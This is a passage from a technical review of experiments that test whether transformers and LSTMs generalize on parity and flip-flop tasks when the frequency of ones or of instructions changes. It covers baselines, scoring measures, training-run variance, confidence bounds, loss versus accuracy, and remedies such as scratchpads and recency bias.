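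The experimenter can also use the formula to check the experiment, by computing A(p) from the fixed-count results and comparing it with the measured sweep. If the two differ by more than sampling error, the program that generates the strings or scores the answers probably has a mistake. The formula does not apply to controlled placement, because the arrangements there are not equally likely.

### What a network could score by guessing

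At p = 0.5, half of all strings have even parity. For other values of p there is a short derivation. Replace each bit by a sign, +1 for a 0 and −1 for a 1. The average sign is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The product of all n signs is +1 if the number of ones is even and −1 if it is odd. Since the bits are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, (1 − 2p)ⁿ. That average is also the chance of an even total minus the chance of an odd one. The two chances add up to 1, so

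P(even) = (1 + (1 − 2p)ⁿ) / 2.

The probability that a 40-bit string contains an even number of ones stays close to one half. It is 50.01% when each bit has a probability p = 0.1 of being one, and 50.7% at p = 0.05. If the experimenter scores only the answer for the whole string, 50% is a good enough baseline at nearly every frequency in the sweep.

Scoring every position changes this, because short prefixes (the first few bits of a string) are mostly even when ones are rare. At p = 0.05, the first bit is 0 with probability 95%, and the parity of the first five bits is even with probability 80%. Writing r for 1 − 2p, the average score for always answering "even" is

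½ + (r + r² + … + rⁿ) / 2n.

With n = 40, this is 50% at p = 0.5, 55% at p = 0.1 and 61% at p = 0.05. A network that scores 61% at p = 0.05 may therefore have learned nothing that works at that frequency.

When ones are very frequent, a guess based on position can beat "always even". At p = 0.95 nearly every bit is 1, so the parity usually alternates from one position to the next. Answering "odd" at odd positions and "even" at even ones scores 61% without looking at the bits, while "always even" scores only 49%. The baseline should therefore be the best score possible using position alone.

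In a fixed-count test, all strings with the same number of ones have the same parity, so a network that always answers "even" scores 100% at every even count and 0% at every odd one. An experimenter who tests only at 4, 8, 12 and 16 ones could mistake it for a perfect network. The test should include neighbouring odd and even counts, and it helps to plot their average alongside the separate values. If the experimenter scores every position, a network that always answers "even" gets 66% on random strings with two ones, 59% with four and 51% with twenty.

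Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, correct for different baselines using a normalised accuracy, (a − b)/(1 − b), where a is the raw accuracy and b is the accuracy of the best constant answer. Always giving that answer scores 0, and a perfect network scores 1. With every position scored at p = 0.05, a raw accuracy of 80% becomes 0.49. If every test string has the same number of ones, the formula is undefined for the whole-string answer, because b is 1 and the denominator is zero. Averaging over an odd and an even count restores a baseline of 50%.

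For most of their yes-or-no tasks, Altabaa and colleagues instead avoid the problem by choosing the frequency of ones that makes both answers equally common. For parity, this is 0.5. For deciding whether all n bits are ones, it is 2^(−1/n), or 0.983 at 40 bits. This solves the problem at that frequency, but a sweep has to test others. At p = 0.9, only 1.5% of 40-bit strings consist entirely of ones, so always answering "no" is right 98.5% of the time.

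Rules that use only part of the string also need a baseline. Suppose a network computes the parity of the first 35 bits and ignores the last five. It is right whenever the ignored bits contain an even number of ones, which happens 50% of the time at p = 0.5, 66% at p = 0.1 and 80% at p = 0.05. High accuracy at low p is therefore weak evidence that a network uses every bit, and the experimenter still needs the result at p = 0.5 to show that it does.

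### Positions and whole strings

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues measured per-position accuracy, the share of all positions at which the network gave the correct parity of the string up to that point. Whole-string accuracy is the share of strings on which the network is right at every position. Last-position accuracy counts only the final answer, which is the parity of the complete string. Reports should name the measure used, because the three can give very different numbers.

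Per-position accuracy does not determine how many strings are entirely correct. On 40-bit strings, a per-position accuracy of 99% means an average of 0.4 errors per string. If no string has more than one error, 40% of strings have an error and whole-string accuracy is 60%. If all the errors are in strings that are wrong at every position, 1% of strings have an error and whole-string accuracy is 99%.

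Averaging over positions can also hide the failure the test is meant to detect. For example, a counting network might use one table for all positions, always answer correctly up to 30 ones, and guess above that. At p = 0.9, the count usually passes 30 at about position 34. The network's average accuracy over positions would be about 92%, which looks like mild damage, but its accuracy at the last position would be only about 50%. A plot of accuracy against position would show the cause.

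Last-position accuracy suits a fixed-count test because the experimenter controls the count only for the complete string. A per-position score on strings with 36 ones includes many answers at positions where fewer than 36 ones have appeared. The formula for A(p) holds for any of the three measures, as long as a(k) and A(p) use the same one.

The choice of positions matters in training too. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parity with feedback only on the final answer, using up to 65,536 different strings of a given length. At 256 bits, none of the transformers learned the task or even fit their training strings. Liu and colleagues gave feedback at every position, and their transformers learned parity at 40 and 100 bits. The experiments also differ in other ways, including length and amount of data, but feedback at every position gives the network a much easier start,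 since the parity of the first two or three bits is simple to learn. A frequency test is only worth running on a network that does well at the training frequency, so an experimenter may have to train with feedback at every position even if only the last answer counts in the test.

### How many training runs

Training the same transformer on parity twice can give very different results. Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on 100-bit strings and tested them at the same frequency of ones as in training. The best of 20 runs reached 99.7% accuracy per position, while the median run reached 84.9%. They mainly reported the best run because they wanted to know whether training could find a solution at all. For a similar reason, Altabaa and colleagues count a task as solved if at least one of five seeds reaches a normalised accuracy of 90%.

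A report should give both the best and the median score across runs. Both are accurate, but the best shows whether a network can learn a rule that works at every frequency, and the median shows how well networks usually do. If one run in ten learns such a rule, the best of 20 runs will show a success 88% of the time, while the median will look like a failure.

Selecting runs by their best score is risky in a frequency sweep. If an experimenter picks the best run separately at each value of p, the points at p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 may come from different runs, and the resulting curve may be better than that of any single network. Altabaa and colleagues avoid this in their tests on longer strings. They credit a seed only if its trained network passes at all the training lengths, and the credited length is the largest up to which that network passes at every tested length. The equivalent for a frequency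 sweep is to keep the runs that pass at p = 0.5, report how many failed, and follow each kept run through the whole sweep.

Averaging over runs can also hide differences between them. Liu and colleagues plotted the mean and standard error over 25 runs, both for their sweep and for their accuracy by count. A mean of about 75% could come from 25 networks that each score near 75%, or from about half scoring 100% and the rest scoring at chance. Plotting a thin line for each run would show which of these outcomes training produced.

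A network that has learned only a partial rule can also pass a threshold. For parity, a normalised accuracy of 90% corresponds to a raw accuracy of 95%. The invented network that is right only on strings with 12 to 28 ones would pass at p = 0.4 with a raw accuracy of 96%, even though it guesses on every string with fewer than 12 ones.

### How many test strings

For a network with true accuracy a, the standard error of its measured accuracy on N independent strings is √(a(1 − a)/N). With 2,048 strings and a network near chance, this is 1.1 percentage points, so a score of 51.5% is not evidence of learning. Per-position scores are usually more precise, but the gain is smaller than it would be if all the answers were independent, because answers within one string depend on each other. Liu and colleagues evaluated one of their parity networks on ten separate sets of 2,048 strings and found a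 standard deviation of 0.031 percentage points. The gap between their best and median runs was hundreds of times larger. Once the test set has a few thousand strings, more training runs are usually a better use of computing time than more strings.

A perfect score needs a different calculation because the standard error formula gives zero. If the true error rate is e, the chance of N correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−eN) when e is small. This chance falls to 5% when eN = ln 20, or about 3. So if the model makes no errors on N independent strings, its error rate is below 3/N with 95% confidence. The bound is 0.15% for 2,048 strings and 0.04% for the 8,192 strings that Altabaa and colleagues used in their tests at the training length.

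N is the number of strings, even when the network gives 40 answers for each. The bound applies only to strings drawn in the same way. A perfect score on 2,048 strings at p = 0.1 is good evidence about strings with four ones, which should appear about 420 times, but almost no evidence about strings with twelve. In a test with a fixed number of ones, 1,000 strings without an error give a bound of 0.3% for that count. For the bounds at all 41 counts to hold together with 95% confidence, the 3 in 3/N has to become 6.7, because any of the 41 could fail.

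Sampling is unnecessary at the smallest counts of ones. Among 40-bit strings, one has no ones, 40 have a single one, 780 have two and 9,880 have three. A program can test all 10,701 in a short time, and the same goes for strings with at most three zeros. The result has no sampling error, and the experimenter gets a complete list of any mistakes the network makes on these strings.

The same calculation gives a much weaker guarantee for training runs. If 20 runs all pass the sweep, the true failure rate across runs could still be as high as 14% (the approximation 3/N gives 15%). To lower that limit to 1%, the experimenter would have to train about 300 networks and find no failures.

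### Why loss and confidence are not enough

A network usually gives a probability for each answer, and the experimenter counts the more probable one as its choice. Training reduces the loss, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the right answer. Perplexity, a common measure of language models, is the exponential of the loss. Because the loss is already available, an experimenter may be tempted to use it in place of accuracy.

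Loss can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same. Suppose a network gives the right answer a probability of 99.9% on every string at p = 0.5, and 60% on every string at p = 0.1. The loss rises about five-hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.51, so an experimenter who looked only at the loss would report a severe failure, even though every answer is still correct.

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, work out when a more accurate network has a worse loss. They consider a network that always gives the answer it chooses the same probability, 1 − γ. If its accuracy is a, its loss is

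L = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ.

The second term is the penalty for mistakes, and it grows without limit as γ approaches zero. Setting L equal to the loss L₀ of some other network and solving for a gives the accuracy that a network with this level of confidence needs in order to match it:

a* = (L₀ + ln γ) / (ln γ − ln(1 − γ)).

A network that assigns 50% probability to each answer on every string has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. For a network that is 99% confident, γ is 0.01 and the formula gives a* = 85%. If that network is right on only 80% of strings, its loss is 0.93, which is worse than 0.69. This could realistically happen in a frequency test, because a network that is very confident on familiar strings may remain very confident at counts for which its rule is wrong.

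To see how often this happens, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer on the parity of strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy every 100 steps over 5,000 training steps and measured each copy's loss and F1 score (a measure closely related to accuracy). On new strings from the training distribution, the correlation between loss and score was −0.94, so copies with a lower loss nearly always gave better answers. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

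That experiment changed the length of the inputs, not the frequency of ones. A transformer trained on 16-bit parity is likely to be close to chance at 128 bits, so the copies may have differed little in accuracy, and the correlation could be different at a changed p. The formula for a* holds in either case because it applies to any set of yes-or-no answers.

Veličković and colleagues also prove that averaging the loss over positions can hide a wrong answer. Their theorem is about copying strings of bits and covers transformers with most of the usual kinds of position signals. If such a transformer confidently copies every opening part of some infinite string, then for every sufficiently long opening there is another string, different in a single bit, that it copies wrongly with almost the same loss. One wrong bit among N adds only about 1/N of its penalty to the average. They illustrate this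 with a string of zeros and the same string with its last bit changed to 1, using a small transformer trained on copying and Google's language model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the losses on the two strings moved closer together, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly collapsed.

Parity at every position has the same weakness. On a 40-bit string, a network could be 99% confident at every position and wrong only at the last, where the answer is the parity of the whole string. Its average loss would be 0.12, well below the 0.69 of a network that gives both answers 50%, and its per-position accuracy would be 97.5%.

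## Parity: what the experiments found

Two groups of researchers tested parity this way in 2022. One changed the number of ones in the inputs to large pretrained language models, and the other changed the frequency of ones in the inputs to small transformers it had trained from scratch. Both found near-perfect accuracy on familiar data and severe failures on strings of the same length with an unfamiliar number of ones.

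### Thirty bits, ten to twenty ones

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) took LaMDA, a family of Google language models already trained on ordinary text, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on a new task. They wanted to know how models handle problems longer than those in their training data. A parity problem can be longer because it has more bits to read or because it has more ones, each of which switches the answer between even and odd.

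To separate the two, they fixed the length at 30 bits. For each string they chose the number of ones uniformly from an allowed range, then shuffled the bits. Training strings had 10 to 20 ones and test strings had 1 to 30. Their parity datasets contained a million strings, so each of the eleven training counts had roughly 90,000 examples. The training range covers about 96% of all possible 30-bit strings.

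Inside the training range the models scored 100%. Outside it they did no better than guessing on average, but their accuracy swung between 0% and almost 100% from one number of ones to the next. Anil and colleagues explain in a footnote that the models tended to give one fixed answer when zeros greatly outnumbered ones, and one fixed answer when ones greatly outnumbered zeros. A fixed answer is right only at every second count.

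Nineteen of the test counts, 1 to 9 and 21 to 30, lie outside the training range. A model that gives one fixed answer below the range and one above it is right on nine or ten of them, so its average is 47% or 53%. That is close to the 50% expected from guessing, although the model's answers are almost completely predictable.

The alternation is also better evidence about the learned rule than the average is. A network that lost the running parity at random points in a long calculation would score about 50% at every count. Here, changing the order of the ones hardly changed the answer, so the answer must have depended mainly on their number. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models count the ones and then apply thresholds to the count. At a fixed length, the count and the share of ones carry the same information, so the experiment cannot show which the models used.

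*Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) contains a proof that may explain why the answer would become constant. The proof covers a one-layer transformer whose attention reduces the string to a count of ones. As the count rises from 0 to n, the score for "odd" minus the score for "even" has to change sign n times. That takes n − 1 bends, and each of the layer's h ReLU units supplies at most one. If n is greater than h + 1, no setting of the weights is right on every string.

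Large language models have thousands of units per layer, so LaMDA's errors did not come from a shortage of bends. But training on inputs with 10 to 20 ones favors bends only in that range. Beyond it, the difference between the scores would follow a roughly straight line, so the answer could change at most once more. This is an analogy, because the proof covers one layer and LaMDA has many, but LaMDA's errors do follow the pattern that this explanation would produce.

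Anil and colleagues also found that networks with the same architecture, the same data and about the same loss on familiar strings could perform very differently outside the training range when only the learning rate or batch size had changed. A single model's result therefore may not hold for similar models. The largest learning rates that kept training stable tended to do best. Training from random initial weights often gave results similar to fine-tuning, in and out of distribution, so the models probably didn't learn to count because of their earlier training on text.

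### The sweep from 5% to 95%

Liu and colleagues compared eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that learns what to keep in its state and what to discard. The LSTM was tiny, with one layer and a state of 128 numbers. They trained both kinds of network to give the parity at every position of fresh 40-bit strings at p = 0.5, then tested them at frequencies of ones from 0.05 to 0.95 and averaged the results of 25 training runs.

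The transformers' accuracy was highest near p = 0.5 and fell steeply on both sides. The LSTM made no errors at any frequency, even though test strings at the two ends of the sweep averaged 2 and 38 ones, counts that almost never occur in 40-bit training strings. The merging of states that van Rossem and Saxe observed would explain the LSTM's result. A recurrent network that has merged all its states into "even so far" and "odd so far" keeps no record of how many ones it has read. They saw similar behaviour on tasks defined by randomly generated finite-state machines, so it is not limited to parity.

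A recurrent network could still be counting, however, since Anil and colleagues point to earlier work in which such networks learned to count from left to right. This LSTM's perfect score at both ends of the sweep makes it implausible that it counts the ones and looks up the answer in a table of familiar counts.

Losing track over long runs of zeros cannot fully explain why the transformers' accuracy declines at both ends, because such runs practically never occur at p = 0.95. Liu and colleagues then ran the fixed-count test, with the ones placed at random, and found that accuracy fell as the count moved away from 20. They present counting as one possible explanation consistent with the results, but they did not look inside the parity networks to confirm it.

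LaMDA's accuracy dropped abruptly at the edge of the training range, while the small transformers' accuracy declined more gradually. The training data partly explains the difference. The small transformers were trained on random strings at p = 0.5, which can contain any number of ones, though examples become steadily rarer away from 20. Anil and colleagues included no training examples with fewer than 10 or more than 20 ones. Averaging over 25 runs would also smooth the small transformers' curve, and could hide individual runs that alternate between 0% and 100%.

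### Why few ones were harder than many

Liu and colleagues' transformers did worse on strings with few ones than on strings with many. Neither of the simplest versions of the counting explanation predicts this result.

A network with a single table for all positions should fail only at high counts, but the reverse happened. A network with a separate entry for each combination of count and position should have an accuracy curve that is symmetrical around 20 ones, because at p = 0.5 a 40-bit string with 4 ones is as rare as one with 36.

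Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the networks learned a correlation between the number of ones so far and the position in the string. After t random bits at p = 0.5, the count averages t/2, so a count of four usually occurs around position 8. Over all positions in the training strings, count and position have a correlation of 0.93. A test string with four ones doesn't fit this pattern, because its count is still four or less at position 40.

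A test string with 36 ones breaks the pattern by just as much, so the explanation needs one more step. A count of 36 would be typical at position 72, which no training string reaches. A network may therefore have learned to associate "four ones" strongly with "early in the string" without learning an equivalent association for 36. Low counts late in a string would then be unfamiliar, and what the network had learned about them would also be misleading there. This is plausible, but Liu and colleagues did not test that step separately.

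They tested the correlation between count and position number by training with randomly shifted positions. A transformer receives a position number with each symbol, and the experimenter adds the same random amount to all the position numbers. In the group's length experiments, which used the same method, the shift was a whole number up to 400, chosen afresh for each batch of training strings. The first bit might have number 1 in one batch and number 238 in the next. Shifts in this range lower the correlation from 0.93 to 0.09. After this training, accuracy on strings with few ones improved significantly.

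This is good evidence for the explanation, because the random shifts don't change the bits, the counts or the correct answers. But the shifts also make the network handle hundreds of new position numbers, which could improve its solution for other reasons. They also leave some information about position, because each position can attend only to earlier ones and a network can use this to work out how far along it is. Finally, the correlation explains the difference between low and high counts but not why the network fails at high counts, since random shifts don't make high counts more common in training.

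### The same networks on longer strings

Liu and colleagues also tested networks trained on 40-bit strings at lengths from 8 to 128 bits, keeping p at 0.5. The LSTM was again perfect. The transformers' accuracy dropped sharply beyond 40 bits. (Shorter strings were no real test, because the network had already answered at every position of its training strings, and bits that come later cannot affect an earlier answer.)

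Randomly shifting the positions raised accuracy on the longer strings a good deal but did not make it perfect, and removing the position signals had a similar effect. This is what one would expect if the networks count the ones. Shifts of up to 400 cover every position number in a 128-bit string, but they don't expose the networks to higher counts. A 128-bit string contains 64 ones on average, while a 40-bit training string cannot contain more than 40.

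In this case the two tests agreed on which networks were robust. They need not agree in general, and the LaMDA experiments suggest how they might disagree. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned four LaMDA models, with between 244 million and 64 billion parameters, on random strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. All four did badly on the longer strings, and model size made little difference. But the failure was less complete than in the experiment with 30 bits and a changed number of ones.

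The reason may be that many of the longer strings had familiar numbers of ones. A random 30-bit string has 20 ones or fewer 98% of the time, and a random 40-bit string does 56% of the time. A network that counts ones can still get such strings right if the extra length doesn't disrupt it in other ways. Changing the number of ones at a fixed length removes that help. Anil and colleagues concluded that, for transformers, the number of ones is a more relevant measure of a parity problem's length than the number of bits.

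### Later experiments

Later studies have varied the number of ones more often than their frequency. The closest repetition is by Shaw and colleagues. In addition to their work on the hand-written parity programs described earlier, they trained eight ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits. The models differed in depth (8 or 40 layers), in whether all layers shared the same weights, and in whether they received absolute or relative positions. All eight scored 100% on strings of up to 20 bits, but between 48% and 52% on strings with more than 20 ones.

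Shaw and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of ones for the networks with relative positions. Above 20 ones, accuracy swung between 0% and 100%, which the average again did not show. They also plotted the average answer at each count, which the footnote about LaMDA had only described. A little above 20 ones, the networks gave the same answer to every string.

A string with more than 20 ones must also have more than 20 bits, so this test did not separate the effect of count from that of length. The scores on all longer strings, whatever their count, suggest that length also reduced accuracy. The four networks with relative positions scored 54% to 65% on these strings. Shaw and colleagues had also trained a network to imitate their counting program step by step. It scored 50% on strings with more than 20 ones, like the others, but 78% on longer strings overall. A network whose only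 weakness is unfamiliar counts can therefore reach about 78% on these data. The ordinary networks scored well below that, so they must also have made many mistakes on longer strings with familiar counts.

| | Anil and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Shaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Pretrained LaMDA models | Small transformers and an LSTM | Eight kinds of small transformer |
| Training length | 30 bits | 40 bits | Up to 20 bits |
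| Ones in training | 10 to 20, equally often | Random at p = 0.5 | Up to 20, about equally often |
| Test | 1 to 30 ones at 30 bits | p from 0.05 to 0.95, and varied counts, at 40 bits | Up to 40 ones at up to 40 bits |
| Transformers on unfamiliar counts | Chance on average, 0% or nearly 100% at single counts | Falling accuracy, worse for few ones than for many | 48% to 52% above 20 ones, alternating with relative positions |

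The trained networks behaved like the counting program, which needs only one layer, even though those with 40 layers had enough to process a training string one bit per layer. Shaw and colleagues had already shown that a transformer with shared weights and relative positions can represent this step-by-step solution. Their program for it has only 7 rules, compared with 31 for the counting program trimmed to 20 ones. They infer that ordinary training favours solutions that take few layers over solutions that take few rules.

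*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* reports an attempt to correct that preference by rewarding simplicity during training on the same kind of parity task. The training objective was the sum of the errors and the number of bits needed to describe the network's weights. A hand-built solution needed about 870 bits and was right on all the longer test strings. Networks trained from random weights with the same objective needed about 2.8 million bits and scored 60% on those strings, little better than the 56% scored by networks trained with the usual objective. All of them were perfect on the training data.

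So the objective strongly favoured the general solution, but training did not find it. Altabaa and colleagues also attribute their failures on parity to the difficulty of optimisation rather than to limits on what transformers can represent, but their networks could not even fit the training strings. Frequency tests are useful when training finds a solution that fits those strings but is not the general one.

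### Making the transformer write down its steps

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to pass the sweep by giving it a scratchpad, where it wrote the parity after each bit. Inputs and results alternated in a single sequence: first bit, parity so far, second bit, parity so far, and so on. During training the experimenters filled in the correct parities, but during testing the network read back its own. Each new parity depended only on the latest bit and the parity before it.

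The scratchpad alone is not enough, because all the earlier bits are still in the sequence and the network can ignore the written parities and count the ones as before. Liu and colleagues make this argument when discussing the sweep. Their evidence is the length test, in which a scratchpad alone brought no improvement.

They therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention favour nearby symbols. The usual form lowers each attention score in proportion to the symbol's distance. If the score drops by m per place, the weight of a symbol d places back is multiplied by e^(−md), and the weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. With m = 0.5, the weight of a symbol 20 places back is divided by about 22,000 before rescaling, while the previous parity, one place back, keeps about 61% of its weight. Counting relies on equal weights over the whole string, and the bias makes these hard to achieve.

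With both changes, the transformer matched the LSTM, keeping its accuracy at every bit frequency in the sweep and on strings of up to 128 bits. Liu and colleagues would not expect a recency bias to work without the scratchpad, because the parity of the whole string depends as much on its first bit as on its last.

Anil and colleagues fine-tuned LaMDA models to write out the running parity, but the models still failed on longer strings. When the input was too long, even the first few written steps were often wrong, although those steps were no harder than in a short string. The group first suspected that the position signals were the cause, so they padded every string with dummy symbols to keep each bit the same distance from the step that needed it. This helped, but large errors remained.

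They then trained four networks to test the effect of hiding symbols that the next step did not need. One network had nothing hidden, one had the irrelevant scratchpad entries hidden, one had the irrelevant input bits hidden, and one had both hidden. The last was perfect on longer strings, though it had little left to learn except the XOR of two symbols. Hiding the input bits helped more than hiding the scratchpad entries. The method is useful for diagnosis but hardly a practical remedy, because the experimenter has to know the right algorithm to decide what to hide.

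A recency bias is a softer way to do the same thing, but whether it works depends on the layout of the scratchpad. Anil and colleagues put the whole input before the scratchpad, so in a 30-bit string each step needs a bit about 30 places back, which a strong recency bias would suppress. The bias works for Liu and colleagues because they place each bit next to the parity it updates.

Another way to get a network to learn the step-by-step solution is to train it on the intermediate values of a program that works that way. Shaw and colleagues did this with their step-by-step program for relative positions, and the trained network was right on all test strings, including those with more than 20 ones. The network that scored 50% above 20 ones was trained in the same way, but on the counting program. Feedback on intermediate steps therefore helps only if the steps belong to an algorithm that does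 not depend on the count. The task was also much easier than learning the whole algorithm, because Shaw and colleagues copied the attention weights from the hand-written program and trained only the feed-forward part.

All the scratchpad methods are slower. Without a scratchpad, an eight-layer transformer computes all 40 answers in one pass through its eight layers. With one, it needs each answer before it can start on the next, so it takes 40 passes, or 320 layers in sequence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up the whole advantage of a depth shortcut, and they leave open how to train a shortcut that still works when the frequency of ones changes.

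*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that if each attention head can look at only one position at a time, the number of written steps needed for parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the string. Real transformers use softer attention, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a parity scratchpad in which the model writes a new entry only when it reaches a 1, which shortens the scratchpad for strings with few ones.

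For a 40-bit string at p = 0.1, that shortens the notes from 40 entries to about five, including the starting one. At p = 0.9, the notes need about 37. The format would complicate a frequency sweep, however, because changing p also changes how much the model has to write. A model trained at p = 0.5 would have trained on notes with about 21 entries, so it could fail at p = 0.9 because the notes are longer, even if it updated the parity correctly at every step.

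## Remembering one bit: the flip-flop experiments

Transformers probably fail at parity when the number of ones is unfamiliar because they count the ones. The flip-flop task requires no counting. A network has to remember one bit, ignore the bits that follow, and recall the stored bit on request. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduced the task to isolate the sporadic mistakes that language models make in long chains of simple steps. The same five researchers had run the parity sweep, but here they changed the frequency of instructions and kept ones and zeros equally common.

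### The flip-flop language

A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. After w ("write"), the next bit goes into memory and replaces whatever was there. After i ("ignore"), the next bit has no effect. After r ("read"), the next bit must equal the stored one. The string w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 r 0 i 1 r 0 is valid:

| Instruction | w | i | w | i | r | i | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
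| Bit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stored bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bits after w and i are random, so Liu and colleagues scored the networks only on the bits after r. Earlier reads in the string also show the stored bit, so the right answer is always the most recent bit that did not follow an ignore.

Like parity, the flip-flop is a machine with two states. A 1 in a parity string reverses the state, so every earlier bit still matters, but a write in the flip-flop erases everything before it. A recurrent network only has to hold one bit. Liu and colleagues proved by explicit construction that a transformer can do the task in two layers. The first layer labels each bit with the instruction before it, and the second attends to the latest written bit.

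### Sparse and dense strings

Each string in the main experiments had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs of an instruction and a bit. The first instruction was always a write and the last always a read. Each instruction in between was an ignore with probability pᵢ, and a write or a read with probability (1 − pᵢ)/2 each. Training used pᵢ = 0.8. One test set used 0.98, which gives sparse strings of mostly ignores, and another used 0.1, which gives dense strings of mostly writes and reads.

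| | Training | Sparse test | Dense test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore probability | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| Write probability | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Average number of writes in a string | 26 | 3.5 | 115 |
| Average distance back to the last write | 10 | 100 | 2.2 |
| Average distance back to the last write or read | 5 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Score from repeating the latest bit | 60% | 51% | 95% |

The distances are in instructions. If each instruction is a write with probability q, the last write lies 1/q instructions back on average, and the chance that it lies more than 100 back is (1 − q)¹⁰⁰. That is about 0.00003 in training and 0.37 in the sparse test. (The averages assume strings of unlimited length. Because a string has only 256 instructions, the average for the final read of a sparse string is nearer 92.)

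The two tests differ in how far they go beyond the training data. The standard training run used 160,000 strings with about 4.2 million reads in total, and the last write would have been more than 100 instructions back in only about 70 of those reads. Dense strings were effectively absent from training. The number of writes in a training string averages 26, with a standard deviation of about 4.8, so a string with 115 writes would never occur in a training set of any realistic size. But the gaps in dense strings are short, and short gaps were very common in training.

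The bottom row of the table gives the baseline accuracy of a network that repeats the latest bit it has seen. This network is right whenever the previous instruction was a write or a read, and half the time otherwise, so its accuracy is 1 − pᵢ/2. It scores 95% on dense strings, so a dense score of 95% is no evidence that a network remembers anything.

### Transformers and LSTMs in 2023

Liu and colleagues tried 64 sizes of transformer, with two to eight layers, and chose a baseline with six layers and 19 million parameters. They trained the baseline 500 times. Apart from a few runs that did not train properly, mostly of two-layer networks, their transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads from ordinary strings. On about 350,000 reads from sparse strings and a similar number from dense ones, the transformers made scattered errors of both kinds. The researchers called these errors attention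 glitches.

The error rates varied widely between runs. Liu and colleagues trained 25 copies of the baseline, combining five sets of initial weights with five orderings of the data, and found that both affected the error rate. The rate could also jump up and down within a single run, long after accuracy on ordinary strings had levelled off, so stopping training a few hundred steps earlier or later could have produced a quite different result.

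They counted any accuracy below 100% as a failure. This is stricter than most benchmarks, but a memory cell is usually a small part of a longer computation. A network that gets one read in 1,000 wrong has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in a computation with 1,000 reads.

The LSTM (the recurrent design from the parity sweep) met this standard. It had one layer and 133,000 parameters, and it trained on a twentieth as many strings as the transformers. It made no errors on sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of LSTM runs fail.

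### Attempts to remove the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers, most of them to find out what would reduce the errors. Training on equal parts sparse, dense and more ordinary strings worked best by a wide margin (the paper gives the ignore probability of the ordinary strings as 0.9 in the main text and 0.8 in an appendix). In 6 of 25 runs with this mixture, the researchers detected no errors on any of the test sets. The other 19 runs still produced a few, so training on both kinds of rare string did not reliably eliminate errors. Passing the tests after such training is also weaker evidence that a model learned the algorithm, because the test strings are no longer unfamiliar.

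More ordinary training helped far less. Training on up to ten times as many strings, or for ten times as many passes over the same strings, lowered the error rate on sparse strings but raised it on dense ones. Neither larger nor smaller networks were consistently better.

Embedding dropout, which randomly blanks out half of the numbers that represent each symbol during training, cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalising the network for spreading its attention over many positions also helped on sparse strings. Fixed rather than learned position signals helped most on dense strings. But Liu and colleagues found it very hard to improve reliably on both tests at once, and no change to the architecture or training method removed the errors entirely. They concluded that only recurrence and training on rarer strings worked perfectly. The second claim overstates the benefit of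 wider training data, since 19 runs trained on it still failed.

### Why a short memory does not explain the errors

A network that uses only the most recent symbols would do well on ordinary strings and badly on sparse ones. Suppose it uses the last n instructions, answers correctly if any of them is a write or a read, and otherwise guesses. It would need n to be around 40 to have a fair chance of making no errors on the 26,508 ordinary reads. It would then be wrong on about 20% of the reads in sparse strings.

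This account doesn't explain the errors on dense strings. When pᵢ = 0.1, the chance of 40 ignores in a row is 10⁻⁴⁰, so a network with a short memory would almost never err on these strings, but the transformers did. The transformers also got well over half of the reads right when the answer lay very far back, where such a network could only guess. Liu and colleagues sorted the baseline's errors by the number of ignores since the last write or read, and found errors at many different distances.

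### Diluted attention

The first mechanism that Liu and colleagues propose is that attention is too spread out. Attention gives each position a score and converts the scores to weights with the softmax function, which makes each weight proportional to e raised to the score. Every position gets some weight, however irrelevant it is. If all scores lie between −s and s, the largest weight any position can have in a string of T symbols is

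1 / (1 + (T − 1)e⁻²ˢ).

With s = 3, this is 86% for 64 symbols but 44% for 512. Larger scores sharpen the attention, but if the scores are bounded, a long enough string still dilutes it.

The formula depends on length, but the flip-flop tests keep the length fixed and change the mixture of symbols that compete for weight. Dilution by ignored bits is harmless if they contribute nothing to the weighted average, because a later step can rescale what remains. Other writes are a more serious problem because they carry bits of their own, and Liu and colleagues suggest dilution by these writes as a possible cause of the errors on dense strings. If they are right, the errors should be concentrated late in the string, because training strings seldom had more than about 45 writes and a dense string passes that number after roughly 100 of its 256 instructions. A plot of dense errors against position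 would test this.

A hypothetical attention head shows why it is hard to do well on both tests. The head scores all written bits equally, apart from a recency bias like the one in the parity experiments. With a penalty of m per instruction, a bit written d instructions back has a weight proportional to e⁻ᵐᵈ. In the worst case, every instruction is a write and all the older bits are the opposite of the newest. The newest bit then outweighs the older ones combined only if e⁻ᵐ is less than 1/2, so m must exceed 0.69.

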